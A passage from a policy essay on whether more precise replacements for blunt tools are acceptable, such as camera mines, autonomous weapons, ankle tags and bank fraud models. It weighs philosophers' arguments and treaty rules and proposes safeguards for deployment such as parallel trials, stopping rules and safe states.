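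Other American evidence is more favorable to the Taser. John MacDonald and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events*, examined more than 24,000 incidents in twelve departments. In the two departments where they could track injuries month by month, injuries fell by 25% to 62% after Tasers were introduced. This suggests that officers used Tasers in place of rougher kinds of force. But injuries are only part of the harm, and a department can injure fewer people while shocking many whom its officers would previously have talked down.

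### Ankle tags and jail

Electronic monitoring, usually by an ankle tag, lets courts keep track of people outside jail. Critics call its growth "net-widening", meaning that courts tag people they would otherwise have released without a tag. *Use of Electronic Offender-Tracking Devices Expands Sharply* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2016) reports, from a survey of manufacturers, that the number of people on tags in the United States rose from 53,000 in 2005 to more than 125,000 in 2015. Over the same decade, the population of local jails fell from roughly 750,000 to 730,000.

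These totals allow a rough calculation. Suppose, generously, that the tags caused the whole fall of 20,000 in the jail population. Then the other 52,000 or so new tags went to people who wouldn't have been in jail. If a day on a tag is a fifth as bad as a day in jail, the 72,000 new tags did as much harm as 14,400 jail places, and total harm fell slightly. If it is a third as bad, they did as much harm as 24,000 jail places, and total harm rose. Some of the 52,000 would have been in state prison or under another kind of supervision, so the true result is probably better. But the jail population could also have fallen for other reasons, such as less crime, which would make the result worse.

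Where tags do replace prison, two studies have found large reductions in reoffending. In Argentina, cases reach judges more or less at random. Some judges often allow tags and others hardly ever do, so similar detainees end up in prison or at home depending on the judge. *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, 2013) used this to compare the two groups, and found that those on tags were 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to be arrested again. *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?* (Jenny Williams and Don Weatherburn, 2022) used the same method in New South Wales and found a reduction of 16 points within two years.

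Both studies measure how much better tagging is than custody for people who would otherwise have been in custody, so they are evidence about m. They don't estimate how many people courts will tag who would otherwise have gone home. A minister who cites them for a general expansion of tagging is therefore using evidence about replacing custody to justify tagging those people too.

Sweden dealt with the problem by requiring a prison sentence before a tag. Under the scheme it introduced in the 1990s, a court passed a short prison sentence, and the offender then applied to serve it at home with a tag. Judges could still undermine this by passing prison sentences more readily because they expected a tag to follow, so the number of short sentences is worth monitoring. That number is far easier to check than what a judge would have done without tags.

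### Estimating k and r before buying

The most informative thing to learn is what limits use of the old tool today. Money, staff, the law, embarrassment or a shortage of targets may limit it, and a buyer can ask whether the new tool relaxes each of these. An agency that has only enough staff to investigate 20,000 people a year should expect use to grow enormously if the new software needs no staff, but a bank that already screens everything should not expect such growth.

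It also helps to work backwards from the condition. If the new tool does a tenth as much harm per use and half of the old tool's uses will continue, total harm rises once k passes 5, meaning the new tool is used more than five times as often as the old one was. Someone who knows the organisation can often say whether that is absurd or likely, even if they couldn't have forecast k.

Destroying the old tool is stronger evidence of a low r than promising not to use it. If an army destroys its old mines as the new ones arrive, r stays near zero for as long as it would take to rebuild the old stock. If it keeps them and forbids their use, r stays near zero only while the rule lasts, and American rules on mines changed in 2014, 2020, 2022 and 2025.

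The estimates will be rough. Suppose a ministry thinks that a new mine is between 3 and 10 times as safe, that the army will lay between 1 and 6 of them for each old one (k), and that between 10% and 50% of the old uses will continue (r). Harm would be 0.1 + 1/10, or 0.2, times its old level in the best case and 0.5 + 6/3, or 2.5, times in the worst. More tests of the mine would narrow only one of the three ranges. If the ministry orders no more new mines than the army gives up old ones, so that k is at most 1 − r, the worst case becomes 0.5 + 0.5/3, or about 0.67, and harm falls even if the new mine is only three times as safe.

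## Deciding whether better than the old tool is good enough

Suppose a ministry has tested a camera mine in realistic conditions and capped the number it will lay, so it can be fairly sure that the camera mine will harm fewer people than the old one. The camera mine will still kill some people by mistake. Under the relative standard, the ministry may deploy it because it is expected to do less harm than the old mine. Under the absolute standard, the ministry may deploy it only if it meets a fixed level of performance, whatever it replaces.

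A fixed limit on errors can block a tool that makes fewer errors than the old one and approve a tool that makes more. Suppose a regulator lets banks adopt a fraud model only if it stops at most one honest payment in 1,000. One bank's old rule stops 20 in 1,000 and its new model would stop five. The regulator blocks the model, so the bank goes on stopping 20. Another bank's old rule stops one in 5,000 and its new model would stop four in 5,000. The regulator approves this model, although it would stop four times as many honest payments as the old rule.

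The first bank's customers suffer because the limit applies only to new tools. If the regulator applied it to old rules as well, the bank would have to find something better or stop checking payments. The second bank's customers suffer because a fixed limit doesn't depend on how good the old tool was. Anyone who sets a fixed limit should therefore also forbid replacing a tool with a worse one.

### The case for comparing machines with soldiers

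Ronald Arkin, an American military roboticist, gave the best-known argument for the relative standard in war. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) summarises his view that machines may come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot can take more risks to confirm a target, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. It may also have better sensors, combine information faster and feel no fear or anger. Arkin concludes that robots should be judged against how soldiers actually behave.

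Soldiers often behave badly. Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots* quotes a 2006 US Surgeon General survey of American troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines admitted to harming a non-combatant unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically.

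People tend to understate their own misconduct, so the true figures may well be worse. But the survey counted people who had ever committed misconduct, so its figures can't be compared with a machine's error rate per encounter. It is good evidence that soldiers fall far short of the rules, but it doesn't measure how far short a robot would fall. An army could also respond by relieving exhausted units sooner or punishing abuse more reliably, and a buyer should compare the robot with an army that has made those changes too.

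Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, made a fuller defence in his 2023 paper *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on that reasoning. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and prone to see what they expect to see, while people who program and activate a weapon make their decisions before the battle, with time to think. Heller would therefore drop the demand that someone control each attack and require people to certify beforehand that the weapon can do its job as well as soldiers can. He also argues that the law already obliges a state to use such a weapon if it has one that would spare more civilians than soldiers would.

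The psychology is well established, but the claim about machines is a forecast. As evidence of how well machines recognise things, Heller cites a Chinese company's software that sorted photographs of consumer products, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people do. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, but a product photograph shows one item in good light, and nobody has disguised it. Testing in calm conditions doesn't guarantee accurate certification either. The Pentagon spent 14 years testing its self-destructing mines at a proving ground, and its 99.99% figure still poorly predicted what clearance teams would find in Kuwait.

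Comparing a weapon with soldiers makes sense only if it would do a soldier's work. An AI anti-tank mine replaces a pressure-sensitive cable, so the survey from Iraq isn't relevant to it.

### Sparrow's demand for perfection

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, opposes autonomous weapons but accepts that machines might distinguish targets more reliably than people when hunting submarines, aircraft or tanks in a limited area. He denies that doing better than soldiers would make a weapon acceptable. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, he argues, it's no excuse that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that when the victims are innocent, the relevant standard is perfection. In his view, Arkin's conclusion follows only for a consequentialist who considers only the number of civilian deaths, and many people reject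 that view of war.

The example is convincing because the killing in it is deliberate or careless. A soldier who takes every reasonable precaution but still kills a farmer he mistakes for a gunman has not killed deliberately or carelessly. An army that sends out thousands of careful soldiers knows that some will make that mistake. If it is still permissible to send them, perfect results can't be the standard for people. We can demand that nobody kill civilians on purpose or through carelessness, but the people who build, test and deploy a machine can meet that demand too.

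Sparrow's objection is much stronger when the makers know of a particular failing. He points out that a machine may be unable to tell a badly wounded soldier, whom the law protects, from one lying in ambush. A commander who knows this and sends the machine to a place with many wounded soldiers is negligent, and statistics about human soldiers don't change that. A buyer should therefore ask for a weapon's average error rate and a list of situations in which it is known to fail.

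### Dignity and responsibility

Some people object to autonomous weapons however accurate they are. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that letting a machine decide whether to use force may treat a person as an object. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, argues that even in war, whoever kills must relate to the victim in some way as another person, and that when a weapon picks the target, perhaps nobody has decided that this particular person should die.

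Heller replies that the crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet doesn't know its victims either, and that gunners who return fire at a position located by radar may not know who is there. The objection therefore applies to far more than robots, but that doesn't make it wrong, because someone could conclude that much modern bombing is also disrespectful. Sparrow concedes that if the robot is only a tool a commander uses to kill, the objection depends on conventions about what counts as respect, but he thinks those conventions matter enough to support a ban.

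However strong the objection is, it can't be a reason to prefer an ordinary mine to a camera mine, since a pressure plate responds even less to the person above it. It can be a reason not to replace a sentry with a camera mine, because the sentry might have hesitated.

The objection from responsibility comes from a 2007 paper by Sparrow. Sparrow argued that if a robot commits what would be a war crime, a court can't fairly try the designer, because the robot is built to act in ways nobody scripted, or the commander, who didn't order the crime, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, thinks this excuses the people who deploy the weapon too easily, because they know it may behave unexpectedly and choose to expose others to that risk. States can also compensate victims of their forces' wrongdoing, as the United States did when it paid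 the families of Afghans whom Staff Sergeant Robert Bales killed on a rampage that nobody had ordered.

Before deployment, a buyer can arrange who will be responsible for errors, although compensation doesn't bring anyone back and a state can refuse to pay. A contract can state who investigates each wrongful death and who pays, and a bank can promise to cover a customer's losses from a wrongly frozen account even if no one was careless. An organisation that refuses such terms is asking the public to rely on an error rate that it won't rely on itself.

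### Tolerance levels and the people who bear the risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller try to justify some autonomous weapons without simply adding up deaths. They start from engineering, where a bridge must withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes but need not survive a flood that comes once in 300 years. They call the reliability a system must have its tolerance level. This level depends on what the system is worth, what greater safety would cost, how bad a failure would be and who would suffer from it. If a system meets it and still fails, they argue, nobody is to blame, although somebody may owe compensation.

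For some products we can judge reliability only over many cases. If the standard for a malaria drug allows hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single patient who hallucinates doesn't show that the drug falls below that standard. An autonomous weapon is similar. The question is whether its standard must allow no wrongful killings at all.

Simpson and Müller begin with the best case for strictness, which is that a country that sends robots protects its own soldiers and may shift the danger onto foreign civilians, who never agreed to it and gain nothing from it. To show what is wrong with that, they borrow a comparison from the philosopher James Lenman, in which a population of 20 million faces a deadly risk and its government can choose between policies E and F. They then add policies G and H.

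| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Whose risk rises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 | |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 | Nobody's |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 | The other million's |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 | Nobody's |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 | Nobody's |

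Policy F saves nine more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that others can be safer. The government couldn't justify F to those million people. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone better off than before. H would be fairer than G, and a government that could choose H should do so.

Simpson and Müller argue that robots can resemble policy G. Civilians in a war zone already risk wrongful death from an army of human soldiers. If including robots in the army lowers that risk, the civilians are safer, and the soldiers who stay at home are safer still. H is not available because replacing soldiers with robots unavoidably removes the soldiers' risk but leaves some for civilians.

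Simpson and Müller conclude that an army may use robots only if the risk to the other side's civilians is lower than it would be with human soldiers alone, and as low as is technologically feasible. An army may not raise that risk to protect its own troops. Simpson and Müller don't claim that meeting both conditions is enough. Robots might make leaders more willing to go to war, for example, which Heller also considers the most persuasive objection to them. But Simpson and Müller prefer regulation to a ban.

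This rule is better than the simple relative standard, partly because r2 is a civilian's risk from the whole force rather than one machine's error rate. If robots let an army fight in three times as many villages, that also raises r2, so a ministry that uses the rule must count expanded use.

The rule also needs a check for each group. Simpson and Müller's reason for rejecting F implies this, but their two conditions don't spell it out. The bank model cut wrongly stopped payments to a quarter of their previous number but tripled them for people who had recently moved to the country. This is policy F on a small scale, because the average customer's risk fell while the newcomers' risk rose. The bank could set a different threshold for newcomers or keep the old rule for their payments until the model improves.

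The most doubtful step is using r1, the risk from the old weapon, as the starting point. Simpson and Müller compare robots with a dam that protects a valley from floods but might collapse. Villagers are better off if the dam is less likely to drown them than the river was. But the river is a natural risk, whereas an army that offers to lower people's risk also created it. Sparrow sees the same problem with consent. Some people in Pakistan's tribal areas reportedly preferred American drones to the more destructive ground operations by Pakistan's army. Sparrow argues that such a choice is close to coerced, because the attacker is offering to threaten people less if they accept the new weapon.

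His point is decisive when the army is the aggressor, because an aggressor had no right to expose the villagers to r1. It is much weaker when the army is defending its own country within the laws of war, because its soldiers would have been permitted to put some villagers at risk. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on whether the army had a right to fight the way it would have without robots.

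### Better than a permitted tool

That problem is an example of a common inference that the new tool must be permitted because the old one is permitted and the new one is better.

Being better than the old tool doesn't justify a new one if the old tool is itself wrong. Michigan's benefits agency made about 44,100 findings of fraud that reviewers later reversed. A successor that made half as many would be a great improvement but would still punish about 22,000 people for fraud they hadn't committed. Kaplan's comparison of camera mines with pressure mines has the same weakness. For someone who thinks it is wrong to lay pressure mines beside a village, it shows that camera mines are less bad, but not that they are acceptable.

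The inference can also fail when the old tool is permissible. The philosopher Joe Horton showed how in 2017 with what he called the all or nothing problem. In one version, two children are in deadly danger. You can do nothing, or you can lose both arms and save either one child or both. Doing nothing seems permissible, because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one child is better than doing nothing, but it seems wrong, because you could save the other without any further sacrifice. So an act can be better than something permissible and still be wrong.

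An act can be wrong even if it is better than doing nothing and doing nothing is permissible. Muñoz argues for this in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* by weighing two things, the moral reasons for an act and the right not to make a great sacrifice. Suppose you could save one child or two, and would lose your arms either way. Your right excuses you from saving anyone, but it doesn't excuse saving one child instead of two, because both rescues require the same sacrifice. Muñoz thinks the opposite view is tempting because we tend to picture actions on a single line from worst to best, with a bar separating wrong from permissible. If that picture were right, anything better than a permissible act would also be permissible.

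But the case seems to have the absurd implication that someone who won't save both children ought to save neither, if saving one is wrong and saving none is permissible. Horton answers that a person who is willing to lose their arms has lost the excuse for doing nothing and must save both, or failing that, save one. Theron Pummer, in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), objects that this asks more of generous people than of selfish ones. He proposes instead that someone who isn't going to save both children has a conditional permission to save one, which doesn't make saving one right when they could have saved both.

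Philosophers still disagree about whether such cases refute the principle that permissible acts are better than wrong ones. Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, considered a similar case about a stranger's arms and kept the principle, suggesting that the availability of a third option can make one choice worse than another. Faraci (2025), in *Better but Wrong*, argues that some of the apparent conflicts arise only if one already holds certain theories. But a buyer doesn't need to settle this, because both sides can accept that saving one child is wrong when saving both would take the same sacrifice.

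For example, suppose an army is allowed to keep its old anti-tank mines because replacing them would cost €50 million, but it decides to replace them anyway. Two designs cost the same and stop tanks equally well, but one wrongly fires at ten times as many civilian trucks as the other. Choosing the worse design is wrong, even if it is safer than the old mines. Likewise, a bank that replaces a rule for freezing accounts with a more accurate model shouldn't defend the remaining wrong freezes by saying the old rule was less accurate if, for almost no money, it could text customers before freezing their accounts.

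Wood uses a similar idea against lethal robots in general. He argues that if a robot can aim better than any person and can safely approach someone to check who they are, it could usually disable that person, so killing them would be unnecessary. This is plausible for a robot guarding a doorway but much less so at 300 metres, where recognising a gunman is far easier than stopping one without killing him. His argument works better for the camera mine. A mine that can recognise a soldier twenty metres away could alert a guard post, where a person could decide whether to fire. If the army has the radios and the staff, it has little reason to let the mine decide alone.

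### What refusing an improvement costs

People who accept all of this may still raise the serious objection that refusing the camera mine leaves villagers to step on pressure mines. In the border valley example, which uses invented figures, the two sides together hurt 22 villagers in a year with pressure mines, seven in a year with camera mines, and five in a year when the army did nothing.

Suppose campaigners block the camera mine, and the army then either gives up mines and does nothing, with probability p, or lays pressure mines. The expected number of villagers hurt is 22 − 17p. That is lower than the seven hurt with camera mines only if p is above 15/17, or about 88%. With three times as many raids, doing nothing would leave 15 people hurt and camera mines 13, so blocking the camera mine would not be worthwhile at any value of p.

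But it matters who makes the argument. The army's own minister can't reasonably argue that blocking camera mines would force the army to lay pressure mines, because the minister decides whether to lay them. An outside engineer or a foreign aid official, who can't stop the pressure mines, can reasonably say that camera mines would spare fifteen people. Pummer discusses a parallel case, in which someone who is going to commit murder ought to do it gently rather than brutally, but still isn't permitted to murder. Similarly, an outsider may urge the less harmful method without endorsing what the army does with it.

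Refusing also does less harm if it is temporary. A regulator that rejects a mine because a safer design would cost the same can tell the maker to submit that design instead. If the maker needs six months and the army isn't fighting, the delay may harm nobody. If the army is laying pressure mines every day, the regulator can approve the first design only for the fields where those mines are being laid, and set a date by which the safer one must replace it.

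### How the law has chosen

Lawmakers have used both standards and several mixtures of them. The Ottawa Convention sets the strictest rule, banning even smart anti-personnel mines, however few civilians they would hit. At the final negotiations in Oslo in 1997, the United States asked for exceptions to keep mines in Korea and the anti-personnel mines it packs with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

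A year earlier, governments had amended the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons. Under the amended protocol, makers must design anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must shut down the remaining mines, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

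These limits apply whatever mine the army used before. But they restrict only how long the mines stay dangerous, not whom they hit in the meantime. They also cover only activated mines, so a mine that never armed doesn't count as a failure, even though a farmer can't tell it from a live one. The contractor in Kuwait reported duds equal to about 3% of the anti-personnel Gators that American forces had used, which is within the 10% limit even if all the duds had armed.

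The protocol's main advantage over the Ottawa Convention is its membership. Russia, China and the United States have accepted it, but none has joined the ban. A weak rule that binds the largest holders of mines may protect more people than a strict one that doesn't, provided the holders obey it.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions takes a third approach. After the M85 study, its negotiators set no failure rate at all. Instead, a munition escapes the ban if it has all five of these features:

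1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can check most of these by opening the shell and reading the design documents, without counting duds on a battlefield. The limit on numbers also caps how many duds a shell can leave. An M85 shell scatters 49 bomblets and, at the dud rate found in Lebanon, leaves about five duds. Germany's SMArt 155 and the French and Swedish BONUS, two shells built to find and destroy armoured vehicles, carry two submunitions each, so neither can leave more than two duds even if its safety mechanisms never work. The CBU-105 carries 40 warheads, so it is outside the exemption however good its sensors are.

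But the five features don't measure how accurately the submunitions choose targets. The third requires each one to be designed to find a single target. It doesn't limit how often a submunition picks the wrong target, such as a bus. The general laws of war still forbid indiscriminate attacks, but the convention doesn't set an acceptable error rate. The EU's highest court also didn't set one for upload filters when it required them to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads.

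### Limits that give way

American policy on cluster munitions shows that a numerical limit can fail without being abolished. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) describes a phased ban that the Pentagon introduced in 2008. From 2019, American forces were to stop using cluster munitions of which more than 1% failed to explode. In 2017, the Pentagon postponed the ban indefinitely.

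By 2017 the Pentagon had had about nine years to replace the old shells and hadn't replaced enough of them. The choice was therefore between old cluster shells and fewer shells, and commanders preferred the old ones. When the deadline for meeting an absolute standard arrives, the standard tends to become relative again unless someone has paid for the alternative. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Ukraine cluster shells that, by the Pentagon's estimate, failed up to 2.35% of the time, more than twice the Pentagon's own limit.

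The 1% figure still guides some purchases. Human Rights Watch notes that the United States continues to buy cluster munitions that the US government says fail less than 1% of the time, and that reports emerged in February 2026 of a deal worth at least $210 million with an Israeli state-owned manufacturer. A buyer who knows the M85's record would ask whether that rate was measured on a gravel range or on soft ground, since a tenfold increase in the field would bring it close to 10%.

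The acceptable false-positive rate is also hard to choose. Sauer asks whether engineers should certify an AI anti-tank mine at one false positive in a million or one in ten million. The answer depends on how much civilian traffic passes. Suppose an army lays 1,000 such mines, each is live for 15 days, and 200 civilian vehicles pass each one daily, for a total of three million passes. At one in a million, the mines would wrongly fire about three times. At one in ten million, there would be a 26% chance of at least one wrong firing. On a closed road with no civilian traffic, either limit would be acceptable.

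Proving the stricter figure would take about 30 million independent trials without an error, which nobody is likely to run in realistic conditions. Sauer's other suggestion, that a new mine shouldn't be worse than the one it replaces, is more useful. Engineers can largely ensure this by keeping the old cable as a required trigger. They could then set a modest numerical limit that tests can check, and use the cable to guard against errors that the tests miss.

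### Whether exemptions weaken a ban

Wallach feared that the promise of a smarter mine would undo the campaign against mines. His worry is a reason to reject an exemption even for a weapon that meets every other condition, because other armies would use the exemption too.

In the valley example, an army that switches from pressure mines to camera mines spares 15 villagers a year. An army that laid no mines but takes up camera mines because they are now legal adds two casualties a year. Counting only these two kinds of army, an exemption would do more harm than good if it drew in more than seven such armies for each one that switched. But if it also made mines respectable enough for one army to return to pressure mines, the 17 extra casualties a year would outweigh the 15 spared by one switch. Wallach worries mainly about armies that would return to pressure mines.

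The record of the cluster munition exemption is reassuring so far. No member is known to have used a banned cluster munition since the convention took effect, although several own exempt shells and have sent some to Ukraine. Lithuania left the convention in 2025 to regain the option of using ordinary cluster munitions, which the exemption does not allow. Banned American shells passed through Germany, a member of the convention, on their way to Ukraine. The dispute over that transit damaged the ban, but the exemption did not cause the dispute.

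The Ottawa Convention's treatment of anti-vehicle mines has caused more trouble in borderline cases. Sauer writes that these mines are exempt as long as they lack anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when someone tampers with it. But the treaty says that having such a device doesn't make an anti-vehicle mine an anti-personnel mine. Members have argued for years about devices and fuses so sensitive that a person could trigger them by accident. Still, these arguments haven't brought back ordinary anti-personnel mines.

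Mines came back because countries withdrew from the mine ban treaty. But an exemption for camera mines would probably not have kept Finland in, since its army plans to buy simple pressure and tripwire mines. The strict rule doesn't seem to have driven Finland out either, so the withdrawals are weak evidence for or against Wallach's argument.

American policy gives him better support. It treated mines with timers as a separate, more acceptable category, and the 2020 and 2025 memos used that category to allow anti-personnel mines beyond Korea. The category was broad, and the government that wanted the weapons could redefine it on its own.

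The cluster munition exemption differs on both counts. Members can't change its five required features without amending a treaty, and those features exclude most of the weapons that caused the harm. But price may have limited the use of exempt weapons as much as careful drafting did, because a shell with two sensor-guided submunitions costs far more than an ordinary one and few armies can afford to fire it in bulk. An exemption for camera mines would face a much harder test if each mine cost €100, because more armies could afford to use many of them.

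## Making the switch and knowing when to stop

An organisation that decides to replace a blunt tool still has to make sure the replacement happens. The old tool can stay in service, people can start using the new one in cases nobody approved, and its errors can rise unnoticed. Five conditions guard against these problems: a trial alongside the old tool, a date for retiring the old tool, limits on use, a record of each use with a route for appeal, and a rule for when to stop.

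### Running both tools on the same cases

In a parallel run, the new tool runs silently while the old one still makes the decisions, as when a bank tries a new fraud model alongside its old rule. This guards against trusting a test that doesn't resemble the real work. It also takes fairly little staff time, because staff can compare the tools by reviewing only the cases where they disagree.

Suppose a bank runs its fixed rule and a new model on the same 100,000 payments, and they disagree on 2,000. Reviewers look into all 2,000 without knowing which tool stopped which payment.

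| | Payments | Turned out to be fraud | Turned out to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stops, model lets through | 1,700 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Model stops, rule lets through | 300 | 180 | 120 |

The rule and the model disagreed on 2,000 payments. The rule was wrong on 1,780 of them (it stopped 1,600 honest payments and missed 180 frauds), and the model was wrong on the other 220. They gave the same answer on the remaining 98,000 payments, so they made the same errors there. The model therefore made exactly 1,560 fewer errors overall.

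The review doesn't show how many errors the tools share. If they share 100, the model makes about a sixth as many errors as the rule (320 against 1,880). If they share 3,000, it makes about two-thirds as many (3,220 against 4,780). A supplier who advertised an 88% cut in errors, from 1,780 to 220, would be assuming that the tools never make the same error. They will often do so, especially if the model was trained on frauds that the old rule had caught.

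Errors that both tools make are harder to find. The bank can check every payment that both tools stopped, since there are few of them. But it would need a random sample of the 97,000 or more that both let through, and by the rule of three, finding no fraud in a sample of 300 would still be consistent with over 900 missed frauds. Waiting a few weeks for customers to report stolen money works better. A benefits agency can't rely on such reports, because people rarely report being overpaid.

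An army can't run this trial with live munitions. A pressure mine explodes when someone steps on it, so every case in which it wrongly went off and the camera would have prevented the explosion would be a casualty. In a war, there may also be nobody who can say afterwards whether the person on the path was a farmer.

The army can compare the camera with pressure mines without laying any mines. A camera without explosives can watch a path and record when it would have fired. A pressure mine would have fired at everyone who stepped on it. Hired testers can only partly stand in for soldiers who are trying to fool the camera.

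The AI version of the PARM, Germany's roadside anti-tank mine, is easier to test. Engineers could set it up without a warhead on a training ground. It fires only when the old cable also triggers, so the two versions can differ only when the cable triggers and the AI checks block the firing. Suppose the cable triggers for 150 tanks and 50 heavy trucks. If the checks block firing on 48 of the trucks and six of the tanks, the new mine would still hit 144 tanks and two trucks. After these tests, the army could lay a few dozen live mines on one road and inspect every firing before laying more. It can test the timers separately, with live charges and no people present, on the soils where it expects to fight.

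### A date for retiring the old tool

The second condition is a written date for taking the old tool out of service, with a method and a budget for disposing of it. Otherwise, the old tool may stay in use beside the new one, which can cancel the whole gain. A promise without a date is easy to drop. In December 2025, for example, the Pentagon dropped its commitment to dismantle old persistent mines.

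Retiring the old tool on the first day is also unwise, because the new one may fail. A bank can keep its fixed rule switched off but ready for three months, then delete it. An army can destroy one old mine for each new one it accepts, so that its total stock never rises and it is never without mines. If war breaks out halfway through, the army still has half its old mines. This is a weakness of the scheme, but also the reason generals might agree to it.

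Sometimes the parallel run shows that the old tool should stay. The security company's rules found three times as many abusive customers as its learned model, and they were mostly different customers. Keeping both then makes sense, but the company should approve the model as an addition and count all its false alarms on top of those from the rules.

### Limits on scope, volume and place

The third condition guards against expanded use. As with the forum's classifier, the approval should state what the system may act on, how many times, and where. Anyone who wants to change one of these limits should need a new decision from someone who doesn't run the system.

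The limit on volume is the easiest to forget, because total harm can grow with use even when the test results stay the same. Software updates should also count as changes, because an updated model is in effect a different tool with no field record.

### A record of each use and a route for appeal

For each decision, the agency should record the data the fraud model used, the score, the threshold, the software version, who approved the action and the eventual outcome. Without this record, nobody can work out the model's error rate in actual use or explain a decision to the person it hurt. People also need a way to contest a decision before it does lasting damage. Since most people in Michigan never appealed, the agency should have staff recheck a random sample of uncontested decisions.

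People killed by a weapon can't appeal, so the nearest equivalent is to investigate every suspected mistake and compensate survivors and families. Investigating is difficult when a weapon works out of contact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that when jamming cuts off a drone, nobody can check what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. Only the instructions people gave before launch remain, so an army should record the target category, the area, the time limit and the civilians it expected nearby each time. A roadside mine can leave more evidence, since it can store its images in a box some distance from the warhead.

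### When to stop

The fifth condition is to set limits in advance on the error rate and the number of errors, and to stop using the tool if it reaches either limit until someone has found the cause. The rate rises if the tool gets worse, and the number of errors also rises if people use it more.

People should set the figures for stopping before they see results, because afterwards the tool's supporters and critics will each find reasons for the decision they already favor. Amsterdam halted its welfare pilot over a gap between women and men that may have been partly due to chance. If the city had agreed beforehand how large a gap, in how many cases, would end the pilot, its critics and its data scientists would have had less to argue about.

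When errors are rare and deadly, choosing how many should stop the programme is uncomfortable. The invented army, for example, has 1,000 AI anti-tank mines with a certified error rate of one in a million, and three million civilian vehicles pass them in 15 days. Even if the mines work exactly as certified, the army should expect three wrong firings. If it stops at the first, there is a 95% chance that it will stop a programme that meets its certificate. If it waits for the eighth, that chance falls to about 1%, but if the true error rate is ten times worse than certified, the mines will have hit eight vehicles by about the fourth day.

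A mine certified at one in ten million could have a stricter rule, because the chance of a second wrong firing would be less than 4% if the certificate were right. For the cheaper mine, the army could pause new laying at the first wrong firing, investigate, and withdraw all the mines at the fourth or fifth. It would sometimes withdraw a mine that was performing as promised, but that seems better than waiting for eight wrong firings.

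Stopping also requires a fallback. If the bank has deleted its old rule, it can text customers to confirm large payments while engineers fix the model. An army that switches off its mines needs soldiers or artillery to cover the road. Without them, its commander will be under great pressure to ignore the stopping rule.

### A safe state when contact is lost

A remotely controlled system also needs a safe state, which is what it defaults to when nobody can reach it. For a mine that soldiers can switch off by radio, the simplest design is to deactivate whenever the signal disappears, but the enemy would then jam the signal and drive through. If the mine instead stays live until a timer runs out, it remains dangerous for up to 15 days after its owners lose control of it.

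A compromise is to require a signal at least once every 24 hours to keep the mine armed. An enemy would have to jam the whole minefield for a day to open it, which the defenders would probably notice. If the army retreats or its radio fails, the mine goes dead within a day. The length of the interval is a military judgment, but someone should make it before the mine leaves the factory. The old timer should stay as a backup in case the radio logic fails.

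A safe state is harder to find in the air. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to hit propane tanks at a petrol station, and it was steering itself with no link to anyone. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Aborting the attack would not necessarily have saved them, because a drone that aborts still falls somewhere. A fuse that stayed unarmed until the drone had confirmed its target might have saved them, although blowing up a petrol station would still have endangered anyone nearby.

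When a system that judges payments or posts fails, the safe fallback depends on who would be harmed. If a benefits agency's fraud model goes offline, the agency should pay the claims and check them later, because a few wrong payments do less harm than thousands of late ones.

### American agencies and M-25-21

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to adopt AI faster. Its memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which could significantly affect people. If such a system "is not performing at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies. If the agency can't properly reduce the risks, it must stop using the system.

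Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists monitoring, human oversight and remedies or appeals for affected people among the required practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices, but the agency must publish the waiver and a justification.

Its main weakness is the phrase "appropriate level", which leaves each agency to judge its own system. Michigan's benefits agency would not have been covered, as it is a state body, but under the same wording it could have pointed to the small number of successful appeals as proof that MiDAS worked. FedScoop also reported that the Biden administration's earlier memo had already required agencies to halt non-compliant uses by December 2024, and the new one gave them another year from April 2025. An agency could therefore keep running a system for sixteen months after the original rule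 would have stopped it.

### The EU AI Act

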